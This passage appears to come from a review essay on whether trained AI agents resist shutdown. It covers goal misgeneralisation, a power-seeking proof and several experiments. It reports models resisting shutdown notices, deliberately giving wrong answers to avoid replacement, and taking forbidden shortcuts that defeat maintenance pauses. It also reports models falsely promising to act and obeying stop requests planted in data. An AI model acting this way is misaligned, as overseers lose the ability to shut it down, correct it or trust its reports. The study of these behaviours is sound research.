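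This would turn "don't do anything I wouldn't do" into "don't do anything I mightn't do", as Cohen and colleagues put it. As with a quantilizer, the agent's safety would come from the base rather than from its own goal, but the limit would hold even where the base had little data. The agent would sometimes have to stop and ask, though less often over time, and staying close to human behaviour would limit how far it could surpass people. Cohen and colleagues also had no practical way to compute the pessimistic base. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of theories, but they are reluctant to rely on that where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the group might leave out the theory that matters.

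## What language models do when training leaves shutdown open

The idealised predictor that Cohen and colleagues studied couldn't rule out theories that fit all its data but diverge later. Similarly, reward can't distinguish between two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every training situation. If nobody asks a model during training to stop halfway through a task, then "finish the task" and "finish the task unless someone asks you to stop" earn the same reward, and something other than reward determines which one the model learns.

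### Goals that tie in training

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated such a tie in CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels with a randomly placed coin, slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.5%.

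In a second experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Going to lines and going to yellow things had earned the same reward in training. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time. Langosco and colleagues attribute such results mainly to inductive bias, a learning system's tendency to pick up some patterns more easily than others.

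More varied training can break the tie. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

### Counting the goals that avoid shutdown

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, conclude that an agent will probably avoid shutdown when it reaches a new state, assuming all the goals that fit its training are equally likely. The agent gets the reward for being shut down only once, but it gets the reward for a state it can stay in at every step. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, a reward of 1 at every step is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$.

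Their proof swaps the two rewards:

| Goal | Reward for being shut down | Reward per step for staying on | Value of shutting down | Value of staying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 2 | 50 | 20 |
| Swapped | 2 | 50 | 2 | 500 |

The agent shuts down under the original goal and stays on under the swapped one, and both fit the training equally well. Swapping a goal that favours staying on doesn't always produce one that favours shutdown. If shutdown brings 15 and staying on brings 2 per step, the agent prefers to stay on both before the swap (20 against 15) and after it (150 against 2). With $n$ states that the agent can keep revisiting, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ swapped versions that favour staying on, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals favour staying on. This is at least half the goals for one such state and at least 90% for nine.

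Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like others to relax. They assume that the agent learns a goal and is patient, that the world has finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can't get from the new state to any state it saw in training. The last assumption is strong for a language model, which will usually meet familiar words and tools even in an unfamiliar task.

The proof also depends on the assumption that rewards are never negative. Suppose being shut down brings −1 and staying on brings −2 per step. The agent prefers shutdown, because shutdown totals −1 and staying on totals −20. If the two rewards are swapped, the totals are −2 and −10, and the agent still prefers shutdown. The result therefore doesn't cover an agent that expects every way of staying on to be bad, which is how people would want it to see a catastrophe.

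*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the result is analytic, not experimental. It also repeats Alexander Turner's warning that trained agents don't necessarily optimise reward. The proof builds on Turner's theorems.

### Do models generalise from similar cases?

Thorstad objects that the goals aren't equally likely, because trained models generalise from similar cases, and illustrates this with a garden snake and an albino snake. Thorstad therefore thinks a model is more likely to honour an urgent request with good reasons than an unexplained notice in the middle of a task.

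The CoinRun result supports the objection. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour in repeated training runs with different random seeds. If training picked at random among the goals that fit, we would expect some runs to produce agents that went for the coin. But the objection is only partly reassuring, because the agent generalised from similar cases and still carried over the wrong feature.

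It can be hard to predict which feature a model will carry over from training. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find training data that looks ordinary but changes a model's behaviour outside the subject of the data. They found 6,575 such datasets for eight kinds of behaviour, including resisting shutdown. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a side effect in 63% of trials and a leading language model did so in 86%, compared with 50% for guessing.

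Because the search selected for surprising data, it doesn't show how often ordinary data has such effects. But they also occur outside experiments. Ye and colleagues mention a dataset of business skills used to train Claude Opus 4.7, which turned out to make the model more dishonest.

The fraction $n/(n+1)$ is a poor forecast of how often trained models will avoid shutdown, because it follows from an assumption that fails even in a simple game. Thorstad's objection implies that the rate depends on what a particular model has learned, which researchers have to measure, so the objection doesn't supply a better forecast.

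### A shutdown notice in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish asked 13 language models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that requesting the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs when nobody had told them to allow shutdown.

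An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate of shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when it was told to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when Grok 4 was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

That last instruction states a ranked rule, but a strict ranking would allow no exceptions. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an instruction, however firmly worded, as "only another consideration the model weighs". It also cites Schlatter and colleagues' finding that most models became more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message.

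Thorstad argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, and that the results for the other 12 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This argument fits the runs with an instruction better than the runs without one, in which GPT-5 and o3 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They used a stricter measure, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only tried to submit its answers early. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

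| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about allowing shutdown | 7% |
| To allow shutdown | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown comes before the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in all 500 runs in each of the last three conditions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the resistance came from ambiguous instructions, because the model was told both to solve the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop it from solving them. In a third of the failures without an instruction to allow shutdown, Gemini reasoned that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle.

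They don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. In their own test, the clarified instructions from Schlatter and colleagues worked less well. Even after 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 runs.

### Why an instruction doesn't reveal a preference

A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post thinks ambiguity is the wrong explanation. In the commenter's view, the models infer that avoiding shutdown helps with the task but currently give more weight to explicit instructions. If so, an instruction suppresses only the behaviour it mentions, and the same reasoning may lead to other unwanted acts that nobody thought to forbid.

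One of the post's authors replies that the results fit a model that stays on only because its current task requires it. The results don't rule out a general preference for survival, but they provide little evidence for one. The author is also more optimistic about instructions, arguing that the worst long-term goals become much easier to avoid if people can state constraints in ordinary language and models obey them.

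A calculation shows why the experiment can't settle this. Suppose one model values finishing the task at 10 and obeying a clear instruction at 50. A second model has the same values but also dislikes being shut down, which it values at −30. The table gives the safety margin in favour of shutting down.

| Situation | Cares only about task and instructions | Also dislikes shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished task, no instruction | −10 | −40 |
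| Unfinished task, clear instruction | 40 | 10 |
| Finished task, clear instruction | 50 | 20 |
| Finished task, no instruction | 0 | −30 |

The two models make the same choices in the first three situations, which the experiment covered. They would differ only in the last one, where the model has no instruction to stop and no work left. Even there, the first model is indifferent, so its behaviour would depend on a tie-breaking rule.

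A model that complies 100% of the time may therefore have no preference about shutdown or a strong preference against it. The difference matters if the instruction is missing, unclear or from a doubtful source, because the model's other values then have more influence. The 88% to 95% resistance rate without an instruction is equally hard to interpret, since the task alone could explain it.

### Forbidden shortcuts in office work

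*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a less artificial test of ten models on seven simulated office tasks. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut that company policy normally forbade. In three tasks, the shortcut interfered with a maintenance pause, a cost cut-off or the scheduled removal of a machine. The other four involved acts such as spending another team's budget, so the results don't measure shutdown resistance alone.

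The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and together they accounted for two-thirds of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. The rate also depended on the version of the task, with 210 runs of each:

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure works | 1.9% |
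| Same, but success is described as critical | 1.9% |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure blocked | 17.6% |

The models took more shortcuts under a vague policy than under a clear one, but whether the shortcut was useful mattered more. They almost never took a shortcut that was permitted but useless, yet they fairly often took one that was clearly prohibited when it was the only way to finish the task. In 69 of the 83 cases clearly supported by the logs, the model had opened the policy or another document stating the limit before it acted.

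Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues then repeated the blocked version with the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the models of the policy, stating the limit in the prompt, and giving the models an approved way to report that the procedure was blocked. The last change probably helps by making the safe option better, since the model can then do something useful without breaking the rule.

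### Knowing who is asking

Biyani and colleagues tested explicit requests to stop in three kinds of test. In the first, the model could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from its operator. The low failure rates in ShutdownMod, between 0.8% and 3.6%, come from these tests. In the second, the requests were unsigned and the model had no way to check them. In the third, they hid a request to stop in a file or database result that the model read during its work. A model should ignore such a request, because anyone able to edit the data could have put it there. The table shows the results for command-line tasks.

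| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

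Without a signature check, the models that stopped most reliably for a real request were generally also the easiest for an outsider to stop. Some of the failures in the middle column may therefore reflect reasonable suspicion, but most models didn't voice it. Across both sets of benchmark tasks, in 77% of the failures without a signature check, the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay, so an operator who watched only for refusals would miss these failures.

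In replayed sessions with real developers, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the signature, so doubt about the source doesn't fully explain them. The stated reasons included putting the task first and being nearly finished. On the software-repair tasks, failures rose from 0.3% near the start of the recorded work to 1.2% near the end.

The models were also most likely to stop when told that the task had been cancelled. In the developer sessions, they failed to stop in 0.3% of those cases, compared with 2.7% when simply ordered to stop. This fits the perfect compliance that Rajamanoharan and Nanda found after the task was done, since a cancelled task also leaves nothing to finish.

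These tests begin when the model receives a shutdown request. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model would get a perfect score if it persuaded its operator never to make one.

### When people leave the decision to the model

Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped when it received a verifiable request to do so, but it did much worse in *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026), where nobody gave it an order. The study tested 15 models in 142 scenarios. In these, a simulated person raises a problem, and the model learns that the right solution would shut down, replace, restrict or retrain it. The person then leaves the decision to the model.

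The models showed what Zhang and colleagues call self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 runs. The rate was 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4% for the newer Gemini 4 Argon. In 70% of the self-preservation cases, the model never took the right step. Among the nine types of decision, those about giving up access or computing power had the highest rate of self-preservation, at 69%, and those about accepting shutdown ranked near the middle.

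The definition is broad enough to include models that object and then comply. It also includes models that hand the decision back to the person, although Nayebi's deference objective would reward an agent for waiting for approval. Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back in 43% of its cases. The basic scenarios also combine eight pressures that might encourage self-preservation, such as permanent deletion and a lack of review, so the overall rate isn't an estimate for everyday use.

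Comparisons between scenarios are more informative. Across 12 basic scenarios, the models blocked the right step in 24% of runs when it meant permanent deletion and in 12% when it meant only a restriction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, however, found that the threat of replacement made no difference once the instructions were clear. A threat to the model may matter mainly when its instructions don't specify what to do, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

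The outcome also depended on whether the step would happen by default. When the model had to carry out the step itself, it prevented the step in 82% of self-preservation cases, often by promising to act and never doing so. When the step was already scheduled, self-preservation was slightly more common (35% of runs rather than 30%), but the model prevented the step in fewer than half of those cases. If a model is likely to do nothing, making shutdown automatic is safer than relying on the model to carry it out.

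Some behavior that looks like self-preservation protects something else. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory showed self-preservation in 10% of runs. The rate rose to 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In another pair of scenarios, models resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64%) as when it would remove the model itself (51%).

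Other comparisons do suggest that consequences for the model itself affect its behavior. On a short knowledge test, models deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence.

These paired scenarios partly address a criticism in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which rated the evidence from two earlier studies of self-preservation as weakly positive. The review concluded that the studies couldn't yet distinguish a model that preserves itself to achieve its goals from one that reacts to the design of a dramatic scenario. Changing a single fact between scenarios helps make this distinction, but it doesn't show what preferences a model would have without any prompt.

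Biyani and colleagues suggest running shutdown tests on models deliberately trained to have misaligned goals. Researchers would then know something about a model's preference before the test, and could measure how far an instruction to shut down overrides it.
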